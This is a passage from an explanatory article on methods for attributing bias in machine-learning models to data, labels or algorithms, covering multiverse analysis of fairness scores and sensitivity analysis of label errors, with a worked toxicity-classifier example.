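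In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) use a similar method to divide credit between the training data and the learning algorithm. They compare an algorithm with a baseline on many random subsets of the data and average the differences. For a gender classifier that performed unequally across demographic groups, the method attributed most of the disparity to the algorithm and a smaller part to the biased data. In another case, an algorithm did worse than its baseline partly because some training labels were wrong, and the method attributed less of the shortfall to the algorithm than a direct comparison would have. Both results depend on the choice of baseline, because the method measures an algorithm's contribution relative to an alternative.

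Other researchers fix the order in advance. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compares a real-world disparity, such as the income gap between women and men, with the same disparity in a language model's answers. It replaces real-world relationships with the model's own in a set order, starting with how the outcome depends on a person's characteristics, then intermediate factors (which might include occupation), and finally the make-up of the groups. This separates existing inequality from inequality that the model adds. But if the steps interact, as the pool and the instructions do above, changing their order would change how much of the difference each one accounts for.

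### Rerunning the pipeline under every combination of choices

An investigator makes many choices unrelated to annotation, such as how to split the data or where to set the threshold. If the apparent effect of labels depends on these choices, the attribution isn't reliable. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, tests this by repeating the analysis under every combination of reasonable choices.

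In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied multiverse analysis to models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They varied nine choices, including the type of model, the treatment of age and income, and the classification threshold, which gave 61,440 combinations. For each combination, they calculated how much the true positive rate and the false positive rate differed between racial groups, and took the larger difference as the fairness score. The score ranges from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap).

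The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. How the researchers balanced the training and test data explained 37.5% of the variance, the threshold explained 8.1%, and the interaction between the two explained another 31.3%. In a second study, they kept each model the same and varied only how they evaluated it, for example by testing it on people from one city or merging all minority groups. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score changed by at least 0.9.

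Very small groups probably explain much of the width of these ranges. The standard version of the score takes the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. If two members of a group in the test set have insurance, the group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one person can move the score by half its range. The score therefore depends on how the data are split. When tracing bias, it helps to check how many people each group's error rate is based on before looking for a cause of the gap.

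Simson and colleagues didn't vary the labels, but an investigator could add annotation choices to the list. Two annotator pools, two versions of the instructions, three ways of combining labels and four base models make 48 combinations, or 240 runs with five seeds each. The attribution to the pool is robust if the new pool narrows the gap under nearly all combinations of the other choices, but not if it does so only with one base model and one threshold.

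Testing every combination may not be necessary. A random 1% of the original combinations was enough to identify the most important choices, although it ranked the minor ones poorly. The shares of variance depend on the options included, so they don't establish which stage matters in general. For example, comparing two nearly identical annotator pools would make recruitment look unimportant, and thresholds would look decisive if one of them were unreasonable.

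### How much label bias would overturn a finding

An investigator who can neither relabel the data nor retrain the model can still use causal sensitivity analysis to calculate how biased the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a more modest goal than estimating how biased they are.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 comments in AAE and 1,000 others. The reference labels mark 800 in each set as harmless, and a model flags 160 of the harmless AAE comments and 80 of the harmless others. The false positive rates are 20% and 10%. The gap would disappear if k of the 160 flagged AAE comments were really offensive, where

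(160 − k) / (800 − k) = 0.10

which gives k ≈ 89. Wrong labels on 89 of the 2,000 comments, or about 4.5%, could therefore account for the entire gap. But this is a worst case, in which every error occurs among flagged AAE comments and makes an offensive comment look harmless. Errors scattered at random would change the gap far less.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automate this kind of calculation in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The investigator draws a diagram of which variables influence which others and sets a limit on the share of wrong labels. A program then finds the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure consistent with the data, the diagram and the limit. The method can also account for people missing from the data, so it covers selection as well as labelling.

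The team tested it on 14 standard fairness datasets. On Adult, a dataset about income, they trained a model to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population were missing from the data, the gap in error rates between groups could reach its maximum. Small percentages can have this effect because an error rate may depend on very few people. If one group's positive cases make up 3% of a dataset, errors in 5% of all labels could affect every one of them.

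Measures that rely more on labels were more fragile. The most robust was demographic parity, which compares flag rates and doesn't use labels. For toxicity, however, it again requires assuming that the groups' texts are equally toxic.

Extra assumptions narrow the range, sometimes too much. Fawkes and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, where the label records whether a defendant was caught reoffending, not whether they reoffended. Assuming that recording errors depend only on whether the person reoffended was enough to determine the false negative rate exactly. The equivalent assumption for toxicity labels would be that annotators are equally likely to misjudge any harmless comment in a dialect, which is implausible if they misunderstand particular words. The researchers recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others one at a time to see which produce the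 result.

A sensitivity analysis can also show where a small amount of new labelling would help most. In the example with 2,000 comments, changing the labels on the 160 flagged AAE comments could most easily overturn the finding. If AAE speakers relabel only these comments and find 20 of them offensive, the false positive rate for AAE falls from 20% to 140/780, or about 18%, and most of the gap remains.
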